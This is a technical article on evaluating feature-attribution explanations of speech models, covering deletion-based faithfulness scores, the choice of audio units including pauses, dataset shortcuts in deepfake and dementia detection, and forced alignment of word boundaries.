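# Evaluating explanations of speech models with word segments: alignment, audio masking and faithfulness scores

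## How deletion tests score explanations of text, and what a speech model receives instead

An attribution explanation scores each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to the output. It can look sensible and still be wrong about the model, so text researchers check it by deletion. They remove the highest-scoring words, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. Speech researchers now apply the same test to stretches of a recording.

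The tutorial notebook *Explaining Speech Classification Models with Feature Attribution* (Shen, 2025) uses a recording of the command "Turn the bedroom heat down" from Fluent Speech Commands, a public dataset of short spoken orders. A classifier gives the recording three labels: decrease, heat and bedroom. To test whether the third label depends on the word "bedroom", someone working with the transcript can simply delete the word, and "Turn the heat down" is still an ordinary sentence. Someone working with the recording first has to decide where the word starts and stops, and then how to remove it. Replacing it with zeros leaves a silent gap in mid-sentence, replacing it with noise adds a sound the speaker didn't make, and cutting it out joins two pieces of speech that weren't next to each other.

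### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution narrowly, as dividing the credit for one prediction among the parts of the input. Each part gets one number, which is negative if the part counted against the prediction. Different methods divide the credit differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If there is a single right account of what the model relied on, at most one of two conflicting rankings can be correct.

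Asking people which ranking looks better does not show which one more accurately reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

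Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because highlighted content words would signal a correct answer, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation simpler than the model loses something and that a determined critic can always find a counterexample.

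### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

The usual formulas come from a benchmark of seven English text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, call the passage an explanation selects a rationale, r. Write m(x) for the probability the model gives to its predicted class on the full input x. That class need not be the correct one, because an explanation should cover mistakes too. Then:

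comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r only)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that removing the rationale lowered the probability of the predicted class. For sufficiency, a low score is better, since it means the probability stayed up when only the rationale was kept. The name can be confusing because a *sufficient* rationale gets a *low* score. Either score can be negative, and a negative comprehensiveness score means that the predicted class became more probable without the words that were supposed to support it.

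Most attribution methods give every word a score and select no passage, so someone has to decide how many top-ranked words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues first used the average length of the human-marked passages in each dataset. To avoid depending on one cut-off, they also removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words) and averaged the results. This average is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. With B levels of removal, and r_k for the tokens removed at level k:

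AOPC = [1 / (B + 1)] × Σ (k = 0 to B) [m(x) − m(x without r_k)]

The probabilities in this example are invented. Given the transcript of the command, a text classifier gives "decrease" a probability of 0.90. An explanation ranks the words in the order "down", "heat", "turn", "bedroom", "the".

| Top words taken | Text without them | Probability | Comprehensiveness | Those words alone | Probability | Sufficiency |
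| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Turn the bedroom heat | 0.40 | 0.50 | down | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Turn the bedroom | 0.30 | 0.60 | heat down | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 3 | the bedroom | 0.20 | 0.70 | Turn heat down | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The term for k = 0, before any words are deleted, is zero, so the AOPC for comprehensiveness is (0 + 0.50 + 0.60 + 0.70) / 4 = 0.45. Leaving out the zero term and dividing by three would give 0.60 for the same explanation, so papers should state which average they used. With the ranking reversed, "the" is deleted first, then "bedroom", then "turn". If "Turn bedroom heat down" still gets 0.90, the drops are 0, 0.02 and 0.05, and the AOPC is about 0.02. The test easily separates the two rankings. However, the benchmark's percentages don't work for a sentence this short, because 10% of five words is half a word.

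A score like 0.45 means little without a reference point, and DeYoung and colleagues supplied one by scoring random rankings. On movie reviews, with a classifier built on the language model BERT, rankings from LIME (a method described below) had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random rankings. On a dataset of clinical-trial reports, where the classifier performed poorly, LIME scored 0.006 and random rankings −0.001. The movie-review results also showed that a more plausible ranking can be less faithful. Rankings taken from the model's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others, matched the human-marked passages better than LIME's did (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking agreement), but their comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.129.

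In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) still describe comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the typical tests of faithfulness. They object, however, that the deletions produce unnatural inputs and that no true explanation exists to compare with. Speech recognition, by contrast, lacks a widely adopted framework for explanations that line up with words, are precise in time and stay faithful to the model, according to *Listening with Attention* (2026).

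### Where the rankings come from

Leave-one-out, the simplest method, deletes each word in turn from the full sentence and records the change in the output. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied this to film-review sentences, scoring each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some scores were negative. In the very positive sentence "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", "bonehead" scored −0.82 because the model did better without it. The method needs only one run per word plus one for the full sentence, but it can miss the importance of redundant words. Another command in Shen's notebook is "I couldn't hear anything, turn up the volume", with the label "increase". If either half is enough for that label, deleting one half changes nothing, so both halves score zero.

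LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), deletes words from a sentence in random combinations. It represents each version as a row of ones and zeros marking which words are present or absent, runs the explained model on many versions, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the rows. Versions closer to the original sentence count for more in the fit. The fitted weights are the attributions, usually limited to a handful of words so that a person can read them. One example in the paper used 5,000 random versions to explain a single prediction.

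Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to the parts of an input. For part i out of M, with f(S) the output when only the parts in S are present:

φ_i = Σ (over every S without i) [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

This is the average change from adding part i, taken over every order in which the parts can be added. In the example of the two halves of the volume command, again with invented numbers, the score is 0.90 with either half or both and 0.10 with neither. Each half adds 0.80 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each gets 0.40, and the two values add up to the whole difference of 0.80. An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the parts, 32 for five words and more than a million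 for twenty, so audio studies approximate. *TRACE* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about sounds, replaces small windows of the waveform with zeros one after another until none of the sound is left, then restores them, recording how the score of the original answer changes throughout.

Gradient methods delete nothing and calculate from the model's own derivatives how sensitive the output is to a slight change in each input value.

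Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values all need a definition of an absent part to produce a ranking, and the deletion test needs one to score that ranking. Sarpong and Commey count this definition among the most consequential choices in Shapley-based attribution. For a sentence, people rarely give it much thought because leaving the word out seems obvious.

### What a speech model takes in

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of numbers that each give the amplitude of the sound at one instant. Speech models commonly use 16,000 of these numbers, called samples, for each second of audio, so a two-second command contains 32,000 samples. If the word "bedroom" lasts 0.4 seconds, it takes up 6,400 samples, none of which is meaningful on its own.

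Many models use a spectrogram instead, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. To compute one, software takes a short window of the waveform, often 25 milliseconds, measures the energy at each frequency, moves the window along a little and repeats. A log-mel spectrogram groups the frequencies into bands, narrow for low sounds and wide for high ones, roughly as human hearing does, and takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. The short slices on which a speech model computes are called frames, and they typically start 10 to 20 milliseconds apart. The window is usually longer than this step, so neighbouring frames share samples, and a frame at the edge of a word also contains some of the next word.

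The classifier in Shen's notebook builds on wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns from unlabelled speech and takes in the raw waveform. The model begins with seven convolutional layers, which are filters that slide along the signal and summarise what they cover (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, *wav2vec 2.0*, 2020). The first layer moves five samples at a time and each of the other six moves two outputs of the layer before it, so together they produce one frame for every 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds. Each frame covers 400 samples. The two-second command becomes 99 frames.

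A Transformer, a network in which every position can use information from every other, then processes all the frames together, so the vector for a frame in the middle of "bedroom" can also hold information from "turn" and "down". For classification, the network condenses the frames into one vector of 768 numbers, and three small output layers turn it into scores for six actions, fourteen objects and four locations. A softmax function converts each set of scores into probabilities, so m(x) exists for speech as it does for text.

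Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, starts from the spectrogram. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained it on 30-second stretches of audio, each converted into a log-mel spectrogram with 80 bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds. Two convolutional layers follow, and the second halves the rate, so the main part of the encoder also works at 20 milliseconds per position. A decoder then produces the transcript one text token at a time. Each token depends on the encoded sound and the tokens before it, so the decoder can sometimes supply a missing word from context. A transcript also has no single predicted class, so the two formulas need adapting before they apply to it.

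### What text supplies and audio does not

A language model receives text as tokens, and a researcher can score those tokens or add their scores up by word. A recording can be divided into samples, frames, speech sounds, words and pauses, and none of these is the obvious unit to score. In *Explainability for Speech Models*, Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) argue for scoring the finest units and grouping them into words afterwards, because the models compute on frames and samples. But in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) found acceptable agreement between explanations from separately trained copies of a classifier only when removing whole words, and only for tasks that depend on words.

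Spaces also mark where written words begin and end, so everyone who deletes "bedroom" deletes the same characters. Speech is continuous, and a word's start and end times must be estimated, usually by a separate program that matches a transcript to the recording. If both estimates are 50 milliseconds late, the tester leaves the beginning of the word in place and removes the beginning of the next one, and the score is then for the wrong stretch of sound.

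Deleting a token from text is easy. The tester can drop it or, with a model like BERT, replace it with the mask token used throughout the model's training. wav2vec 2.0 has a rough equivalent. During pre-training, Baevski and colleagues replaced about half of all frames with a learned mask vector, in spans that averaged 299 milliseconds, about as long as a short word. But this vector goes in after the convolutional layers, so a tester who can only edit the sound file cannot use it, and the unmasked frames next to a span still contain some sound from inside it.

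The original Whisper models had no such masking in training, although a later large version added SpecAugment, which blanks out patches of the spectrogram. These models process silence as a kind of sound, so it can't substitute for a mask token. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to output a no-speech marker for audio without speech. When *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) replaced entire clips with zeros, two audio classifiers gave "Silence" as their top label and a third gave "Music".

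*Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* argues that no fill for masked audio can guarantee a neutral response, because a trained classifier responds to the acoustic character of the fill itself.

Finally, a written word carries little besides its identity and its place in the sentence, while a spoken word also carries pitch, loudness, speaking rate, the speaker's voice and the sound of the room. Fucci and colleagues give the pair "You got the joke right" and "You got the joke, right?", which use the same words but differ in meaning because of the pause and intonation. Silencing "right" removes both the word and its intonation, so we can't tell from a fall in the output which of them mattered. Some properties don't belong to any particular word. Ribeiro and colleagues describe this problem in images. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no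 single patch explains the label, because the tint is everywhere. Similarly, if a classifier infers a speaker's gender from pitch, removing any one word would leave the pitch of the voice in the rest of the command.

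## Choosing the unit: fixed windows, phonemes, words or pauses

A tester has to divide a recording into units before ranking them, and the choice of units limits what the explanation can show. For example, if the only units are words, the ranking can't identify a pause as the most important part. Possible units include single samples, frames, windows of equal length, phonemes (the speech sounds that make up words, such as the three in "heat"), whole words and the pauses around them.

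Short units assume the least about the model, which computes on frames. But 20 milliseconds of speech sounds like a click, and a listener who learns that frame 61 mattered still has to look up which word it came from. Phonemes are easier to recognise, at least with some training in phonetics, and words need no such training. A word gets only one score, though, so the score can't separate the effect of a vowel from that of the consonant next to it.

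### How many model runs each unit needs

For a three-second recording of ten words with three pauses, the table gives the number of units, the number of runs leave-one-out needs, and the number of subsets an exact Shapley calculation has to cover. The phoneme count assumes that each phoneme lasts 78 milliseconds, the average in a dataset described below.

| Unit | Number in 3 seconds | Leave-one-out runs | Subsets |
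| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samples | 48,000 | 48,001 | 2^48,000 |
| Frames (20 ms) | about 150 | 151 | 2^150, about 1.4 × 10^45 |
| Equal windows (70 ms) | 43 | 44 | 2^43, about 8.8 trillion |
| Phonemes | about 38 | 39 | 2^38, about 275 billion |
| Words and pauses | 13 | 14 | 2^13 = 8,192 |
| Words | 10 | 11 | 2^10 = 1,024 |

A model that processes 100 versions a second would need about ten seconds for every subset of the ten words and 87 years for every subset of the phonemes. Adding the three pauses to the words multiplies the work by only eight.

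LIME and the approximations to Shapley values avoid the full computation, but short units still make their estimates worse. A linear model has 11 numbers to fit for ten words and 151 for 150 frames. Each frame also has a smaller effect, which random variation hides more easily. Short units also make the altered recordings stranger. If each 10-millisecond span of the three seconds has a 50% chance of being removed, the sound switches between speech and fill about 150 times, compared with four or five times for ten words.

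### Equal windows against hand-marked phonemes

Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, compared units on TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences in which linguists marked the start and end of every phoneme by hand. With these marks, a tester can at least compare the explanation of an output "d" with the place where the speaker said it. Wu notes in a later thesis, *Robustness and Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition and Speaker Verification* (2025), that evaluations without such a reference often rely on user studies, which are subjective and hard to reproduce.

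The experiment used one sentence that all 630 speakers had read, and a phoneme recogniser built with the Kaldi toolkit. To explain one phoneme in the output, Wu and colleagues replaced random segments of the audio with zeros, ran the recogniser again and lined up the new output with the old one. They recorded a 1 if the phoneme was still there and a 0 if it wasn't, then fitted LIME's linear model to many such results. An explanation counted as a hit if the hand-marked segment for that phoneme was among its top-ranked segments.

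The experiments compared three versions of LIME. Plain LIME masked TIMIT's hand-marked segments anywhere in the sentence. LIME-WS masked only the segments inside a short window that slid along the recording, because distant sounds rarely change a given phoneme. LIME-TS kept the sliding window but replaced the hand-marked segments with equal 70-millisecond slices.

| Method | Hit in top 1 | Hit in top 3 | Hit in top 5 | Random ranking, top 3 |
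| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 40% | 62% | 67% | 6% |
| LIME-WS | 49% | 76% | 83% | 9% |
| LIME-TS | 86% | 96% | 97% | 12% |

The rise from 62% to 76% is good evidence for masking close to the phoneme, since LIME and LIME-WS share the same segments and definition of a hit. The rise to 96% is harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues counted a hit if *any* slice overlapping the true segment ranked high enough, which they suggest made high scores easier to reach. Phonemes don't line up with the 70-millisecond slices, and by their estimate nearly 40% of the true segments overlap more than one slice, usually two. The share may well be higher, because any segment longer than 70 milliseconds overlaps at least two.

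Suppose a phoneme lasts from 100 to 178 milliseconds. It overlaps the slices from 70 to 140 and from 140 to 210, and either counts as correct. An explanation that picks the neighbouring phoneme is wrong with hand-marked segments, but one that picks the neighbouring slice is often still correct. Random rankings gain little from this (12% with slices against 9% with phoneme segments) because most of their picks are far from the phoneme. A ranking whose picks are already close to the phoneme can gain far more. Counting only the slice with the largest overlap as correct would show how much of the advantage is real. As it stands, the result doesn't show that equal slices locate a phoneme better than phoneme segments do.

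The hit rate also depends on the recogniser. With plain LIME, the top three contained the true segment for 62% of men's phonemes and 54% of women's, a gap Wu and colleagues attribute to training data that was 70% male. The hand-marked segment shows where the speaker produced the sound, but the recogniser may also have used evidence from elsewhere in the recording. If it identified an indistinct "d" from the vowel after it, an explanation that ranked the vowel first would be faithful but still count as a miss.

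Equal slices do have one clear practical advantage, which is that they need no transcript and no program to find boundaries.

### Phoneme scores do not add up to word scores

For a classifier of spoken commands, phonemes can get very different importance scores from the words that contain them. The master's thesis *Explainable AI for Speech Data* (Gatto, 2025) applied leave-one-out at both levels to one recording of "Turn up the bedroom heat". The classifier, a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, correctly labeled it "increase", "heat" and "bedroom". Removing the word "heat" lowered the probability of the label "heat" by 0.550, while removing any one of the word's three phonemes lowered it by 0.000.

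The three sounds may be redundant, like the two halves of the volume command. Similarly, "up" scored 0.545 as a whole word, while its two phonemes scored 0.175 and 0.006. In "bedroom", however, the first vowel alone scored 0.968, almost as much as the whole word at 0.997.

The vowel of "the" scored 0.738 for the label "bedroom", which looks wrong because removing the whole word scored only 0.087. Gatto suggests that the phoneme boundaries may be off, so that the segment contains some of the "b" in "bedroom", that the two sounds blend in speech, or that the model uses cues a person wouldn't expect. The first explanation seems the simplest, since removing more of the same sound should not normally have a smaller effect. Boundary errors matter more for phonemes in any case, because an error of 30 milliseconds is a small part of a 400-millisecond word but more than a third of an average phoneme.

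Gatto's program can also join two or three neighbouring phonemes into one unit, roughly a syllable, without crossing a word boundary. Joining phonemes reduces redundancy and makes boundary errors smaller relative to the unit. These units may suit a tester who wants to know which part of a long word matters.

### Agreement between nine copies of a classifier

One recording can't show whether this is typical. Shen and colleagues tested whole datasets and used a different criterion, whether a method gives the same answer for models that ought to be alike. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 nine times for each task, changing only the random seed. One task was intent classification on Fluent Speech Commands, which labels action, object and location. The others were identifying the speaker and the speaker's gender, using 12,040 recordings of 40 people from the public collection Common Voice. Accuracy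 was 99% or higher on every task. They assumed that such similar models rely on similar parts of a recording, so a reliable method should highlight the same parts for all nine.

To measure this, they took the 20% of units with the highest scores for each model and calculated how many two models had in common. For models i and j, with attributions A_i and A_j and N recordings:

inter-seed agreement = (1/N) × Σ (n = 1 to N) |top20(A_i)_n ∩ top20(A_j)_n| / |top20(A_i)_n|

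Nine models make 36 pairs. A value of 1 means that the two models in a pair always share the same top units, and shuffled scores give about 0.2. The value measures only reliability, since a method could score 1 on every pair and still be wrong about all nine models.

The study compared two gradient methods and two masking methods. Saliency uses the gradient at the recording itself, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from silence to the recording. The masking methods were LIME and feature ablation, also called leave-one-out. For these two, the study grouped the waveform into 10-millisecond spans, the finest division that was feasible to compute. It also scored spectrograms and the output of the model's convolutional layers, which were kept fixed so that all nine copies of the model received identical frames.

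At this fine resolution, agreement was mostly below 0.6. Integrated gradients generally did best, with a median of about 0.7 in one case (gender, scored on the convolutional output), though the pairs varied widely. LIME was barely above the shuffled scores in most cases, which is unsurprising because it has to estimate hundreds of small effects from random samples.

Masking whole words from the start worked better than computing fine scores and combining them afterwards. Shen and colleagues summed the scores within 20-millisecond frames, and in a separate test averaged them within each word. Neither helped much, and agreement on the intent labels never rose above 0.6. With whole words masked, agreement on those labels was much higher and depended less on whether the method worked on the waveform, the spectrogram or the convolutional output. Gatto's example suggests why. If removing any small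 piece of "heat" changes nothing, the pieces have scores near zero. An average of those scores is mostly noise and doesn't measure how the model responds to losing the whole word.

Averaging the frame scores in each word stops long words from ranking highest on length alone, but it can also rank a word below one with a smaller total. For example, a word of 40 frames that score 0.01 each has a total of 0.40 and an average of 0.01, while a word of five frames that score 0.03 each has a total of 0.15 and an average of 0.03.

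The agreement measure is coarse when the units are words. In a five-word command, the top 20% is a single word, so two models score 1 on that recording if they share the top word and 0 if they don't. They score 1 even if they disagree about the other four words, and a swap between the top two words gives 0 even if their scores are as close as 0.41 and 0.40. High agreement on intent labels therefore shows that the models usually share their most important word, but it reveals little about the rest of the ranking. This coarseness can't explain why masking words did better than averaging within them, because both methods were compared word by word.

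For gender and speaker identity, no combination of method and unit was consistently reliable, even with word masking. Shen and colleagues think the evidence for these tasks is spread redundantly over the whole recording, so all the word scores are small and which word ranks first is random. Agreement was also lower for the location label than for action and object, which they tentatively attribute to redundant words.

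The low agreement between explanations may also reflect real differences between the models. With several sufficient cues available, the nine training runs could have produced classifiers that rely on different ones, so accurate explanations of them would disagree. The classifiers gave almost identical answers overall, but on the few recordings where at least one made a mistake, their agreement on gender was only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. That is a small sample of hard cases, but it means real differences are possible. Either way, a user learns very little from a ranking of words for a gender classifier.

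### Pauses as evidence

Word-level explanations usually leave out pauses. Shen and colleagues averaged scores within words and discarded everything the alignment had not marked as a word. This is probably harmless for voice commands, but in deepfake detection it can discard the main evidence.

The standard benchmark for this task, ASVspoof 2019, contains genuine and synthetic speech. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that its genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the start and end, because speech synthesisers usually produce none. They gave a small network only the length of each recording's opening silence, and it reached an equal error rate of 15.1%. This means that at the threshold where the two error rates match, it rejected 15.1% of genuine recordings and accepted 15.1% of fakes. Guessing gives 50%. When they trained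 a full detector on unaltered audio and trimmed the silences from the test recordings only, its error rate rose from 7.35% to 35.32%.

The problem persists with newer models. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trained small classifiers on each of the 12 Transformer layers of WavLM, a model pre-trained on unlabelled speech. On the same benchmark, the median opening silence was 0.77 seconds for genuine recordings and 0.05 seconds for fakes. Trimming silence from the test audio raised the classifiers' error rates by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer.

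Some of that rise could occur because the classifiers hadn't been trained on trimmed audio, so Elabid and Arar also trained classifiers on trimmed recordings. For one classifier on layer 4, the error rate was 1.48% with silence kept in all the audio, 7.75% with silence removed only from the test audio, and 5.99% with silence removed from both the training and test audio. Retraining reversed less than a third of the increase, so most of it seems to come from losing evidence in the silence.

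The same detectors hardly used silence on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures. The fakes in this collection had longer opening silences than the genuine recordings, and trimming the test audio changed the error rate by at most 1.1 points. A faithful explanation of the same detector should therefore tend to give silence a high score on ASVspoof and a low one on In-the-Wild.

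A pause can affect a model's output through its length or through the faint sound it contains. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) reports experiments that masked either the silence or everything else. The proportion of silence mattered for detecting text-to-speech, while the content of the silence mattered for detecting voice conversion, which makes one person's recorded speech sound like another's. A tester can partly separate the effects of length and content, because splicing out a pause removes both, while replacing its sound with a different background keeps the length.

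If a tester doesn't score pauses, they stay in every altered recording, and the word scores can be misleading. In an invented example, a detector gives a recording a 0.95 probability of being genuine, and still gives 0.90 when every word is masked. The Shapley values for the words must then add up to 0.05. A chart scaled to the largest value will still show the top-ranked word as a tall bar, although the words together account for almost none of the prediction.

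### Pauses in dementia detection

Pauses are a legitimate clue in dementia detection. *Automated pause analysis of connected speech from story recall* found that 25 people with mild cognitive impairment made longer pauses on average when retelling a story than 25 matched people without it. *Integrating Pause Information with Word Embeddings in Language Models* (2025) found that pauses over 0.8 seconds were more frequent and longer among people with Alzheimer's disease. Models can use this information even without audio. According to the editorial *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, Yuan and colleagues marked pauses in written transcripts and reached 89.6% accuracy with a language model.

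The benefit of including pauses is less certain. In *LLM-Anchored Paralinguistic Enrichment for Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) added one marker to the transcript for a pause of more than half a second, two for more than a second and three for more than two seconds. They tested each person with a model trained on everyone else. Pause markers raised the number of correct diagnoses from 97 to 99 out of 108 people in one dataset and lowered it from 146 to 144 out of 166 in another, though differences of two people could easily be chance. Adding markers for drawn-out words as well brought the totals to 103 and 152. Pauses may be more informative in combination with other timing cues, which leave-one-out on pauses alone would miss.

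The sound inside pauses, apart from their length, poses a problem for dementia research similar to the one in deepfake detection. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. They cut the silent stretches out of recordings from the Pitt corpus, the largest public dataset for the task, and joined them together, which removed the information about how long each pause had been. A wav2vec 2.0 classifier trained on the joined silences still detected Alzheimer's disease with 98.9% accuracy.

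Background noise revealed the diagnosis. After Liu and colleagues reduced the noise and evened out the volume, accuracy on the silent stretches fell to 63.1%. It was 56.7% and 61.3% on two datasets that their organisers had already cleaned in this way. Another test came closer to showing what a model trained on speech relies on. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the speech of patients and healthy volunteers, then tested it on the *interviewers'* speech. It identified the interviewee's diagnosis 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% in the same test on a Mandarin dataset.

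Scoring pauses one at a time could easily miss a classifier's reliance on background noise. The noise continues underneath the words, so the classifier loses little when one pause is masked, and every pause may score near zero. Masking all the words and keeping all the pauses is more informative, because a classifier that relies on the noise would still make the same prediction.

Other clinical datasets may have similar faults. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) compared classifiers trained on full recordings with classifiers trained only on the parts without speech. With wav2vec 2.0 features, the non-speech classifiers scored slightly higher for dysarthria, a disorder of speech muscle control (an F1 score of 0.90 against 0.87, where 1 is perfect), and the same for depression (0.74 for both). They scored lower on two Parkinson's disease datasets (0.65 against 0.75, and 0.46 against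 0.74). The dysarthria dataset has only 15 speakers, about three of them in the test set, so small differences in its scores mean little. In the depression dataset, always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66.

A pause may also contain information that a given model does not use. Jouaiti and Ma trained a new classifier on the non-speech audio, as Liu and colleagues did in their main experiment. This shows that the label can leak through the background, but not whether a model trained on full recordings relies on the leak. A deletion test on that model can show this only if the pauses are units.

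### Matching the unit to the task

A workable rule is to choose the shortest unit whose removal takes away a whole piece of evidence the task could depend on.

The word is the suitable unit for intent classification and other tasks that someone could do from a transcript. Phonemes are worth adding when the question concerns one sound, as in phoneme recognition, or when a single word dominates and the tester wants to know which part of it matters. In that case the tester should mask only near the sound of interest. Without a transcript, equal windows about as long as a phoneme are a reasonable substitute, provided that the rule for a match is as strict as it would be for phonemes.

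For deepfake detection and clinical diagnosis, the units should cover every pause, including the silences at the start and end of the recording. The tester has to state the shortest silence that counts as a pause. The study of story recall used 80 milliseconds and Wei and colleagues used 500, and the lower threshold produces many more units.

Time segments of any kind are unlikely to work well for speaker identity or gender. Shen and colleagues suggest scoring frequency bands, loudness or pitch instead.

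Two extra runs will often show whether pauses matter, one with all the words masked and one with all the pauses masked. If the prediction holds without the words, or no longer holds without the pauses, the pauses need their own scores. The audio that replaces masked segments needs to be chosen with some care, because replacing words with silence adds more of the signal that a silence-sensitive detector responds to.

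## Finding where each word starts and ends

Forced aligners are programs that estimate when each word in a transcript starts and ends. People also use them to time subtitles, where an error of 100 milliseconds hardly matters. In a deletion test, the same error can leave a third of a 300-millisecond word in place.

### From a transcript to sample numbers

The transcript can come from the dataset or from a speech recogniser. Shen and colleagues aligned existing transcripts with the Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA), a free program widely used in phonetics research. In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024) got both the words and their times from WhisperX, which adds an aligner to Whisper.

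Multiplying a time in seconds by the sampling rate gives a sample number. At 16,000 samples per second, a word that lasts from 1.00 to 1.30 seconds starts at sample 16,000 and ends at sample 20,800, so the tester masks those 4,800 samples. The times have to come from the same version of the recording that the model receives. *Where Words Begin and End* (Zolkepli, 2026) found that converting telephone-quality audio to MP3 and back delayed the sound by 138 milliseconds. If the tester aligned the original but masked the converted copy, the mask would start too early and miss almost half of a 300-millisecond word.

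The tester also has to decide what to do with the gaps between words. Pastor and colleagues left them out, assuming that stretches without words carry no meaning and so don't affect the classification. The deepfake and dementia detectors show that real pauses can affect it. The assumption can also fail because many gaps aren't pauses at all. Zolkepli examined 32.3 million words of Malaysian speech aligned with ctc-forced-aligner, a popular package. Over 99.9% of word boundaries had a gap, and about half had a gap of at least 0.1 seconds. In read speech aligned with MFA, only 12% to 23% of boundaries had any gap. A separate speech detector found speech at the midpoint of 85% to 92% of the supposed pauses in the Malaysian data. Leaving such gaps out keeps pieces of words in every altered recording, while scoring them as pauses attributes the effect of speech to silence.

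One remedy is to split each gap equally between the words on either side. With the same alignment model, a decoder that did this had a mean boundary error of 29.2 milliseconds on TIMIT, compared with 37.5 milliseconds for one that left the gaps open. But it also gave the last word all the silence that followed, so on short telephone clips that word typically ended 78 milliseconds late. A sensible compromise is to split short gaps this way and make a gap a separate pause unit only if it is both long and quiet.

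### How the main aligners work

MFA uses a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a sequence of states that we can't observe directly. *Tradition or Innovation* (Rousso, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. MFA first uses a pronunciation dictionary to convert each word into phonemes, then represents each phoneme as a chain of at least three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. Every 10 milliseconds, it summarises a 25-millisecond window of sound in 39 numbers, and a trained acoustic model calculates how probable those numbers are in each state.

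The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable path through the states. At each frame, the path can stay in its current state or move to the next one, and the algorithm keeps only the most probable path reaching each state so far. A word ends at the frame where the path leaves the word's last state. The path assigns every frame to a phoneme or to silence, so no audio between words is left unlabelled.

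WhisperX cuts the recording into chunks of up to 30 seconds, transcribes them with Whisper and aligns the text with the audio using a different kind of model, wav2vec 2.0. This model was trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which the model outputs either a character or a "blank" at each frame. Training rewards the right characters in the right order, regardless of when they appear. Models trained this way learn to output each character for only a frame or two and blanks the rest of the time.

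A CTC aligner also runs a Viterbi search, but through the known characters, with blanks allowed between them. It marks a word as starting at its first character and ending at its last, which tends to make the word too short. Zolkepli measured this on 11,025 words from TIMIT, using a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model called MMS. In the median word, 67% of the frames were blank. The first character typically appeared 33 milliseconds after the hand-marked start, and the last finished 26 milliseconds before the hand-marked end.

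Whisper has no frame-by-frame output to align, but its attention weights give some indication of timing. As the decoder produces each token, these weights set how much it draws on each 20-millisecond position in the encoded sound. The weights for all the tokens form a grid of tokens against time. Dynamic time warping, a search much like Viterbi's, finds the path that moves forward through this grid and collects the most weight. Whisper computes many sets of weights for each token, and only some follow the speech, so someone has to choose which to use.

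Gradients can also supply the timing. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, calculate how sensitive each token's probability is to each frame of the input. For token a_s and frame x_t:

G(s, t) = log ‖ ∇_{x_t} log p(a_s | earlier tokens, recording) ‖

The method normalises each token's scores over time, gives quiet frames less weight, and uses a Viterbi search to find the best path through the words and silences. It needs no extra training and works with any recogniser that has gradients.

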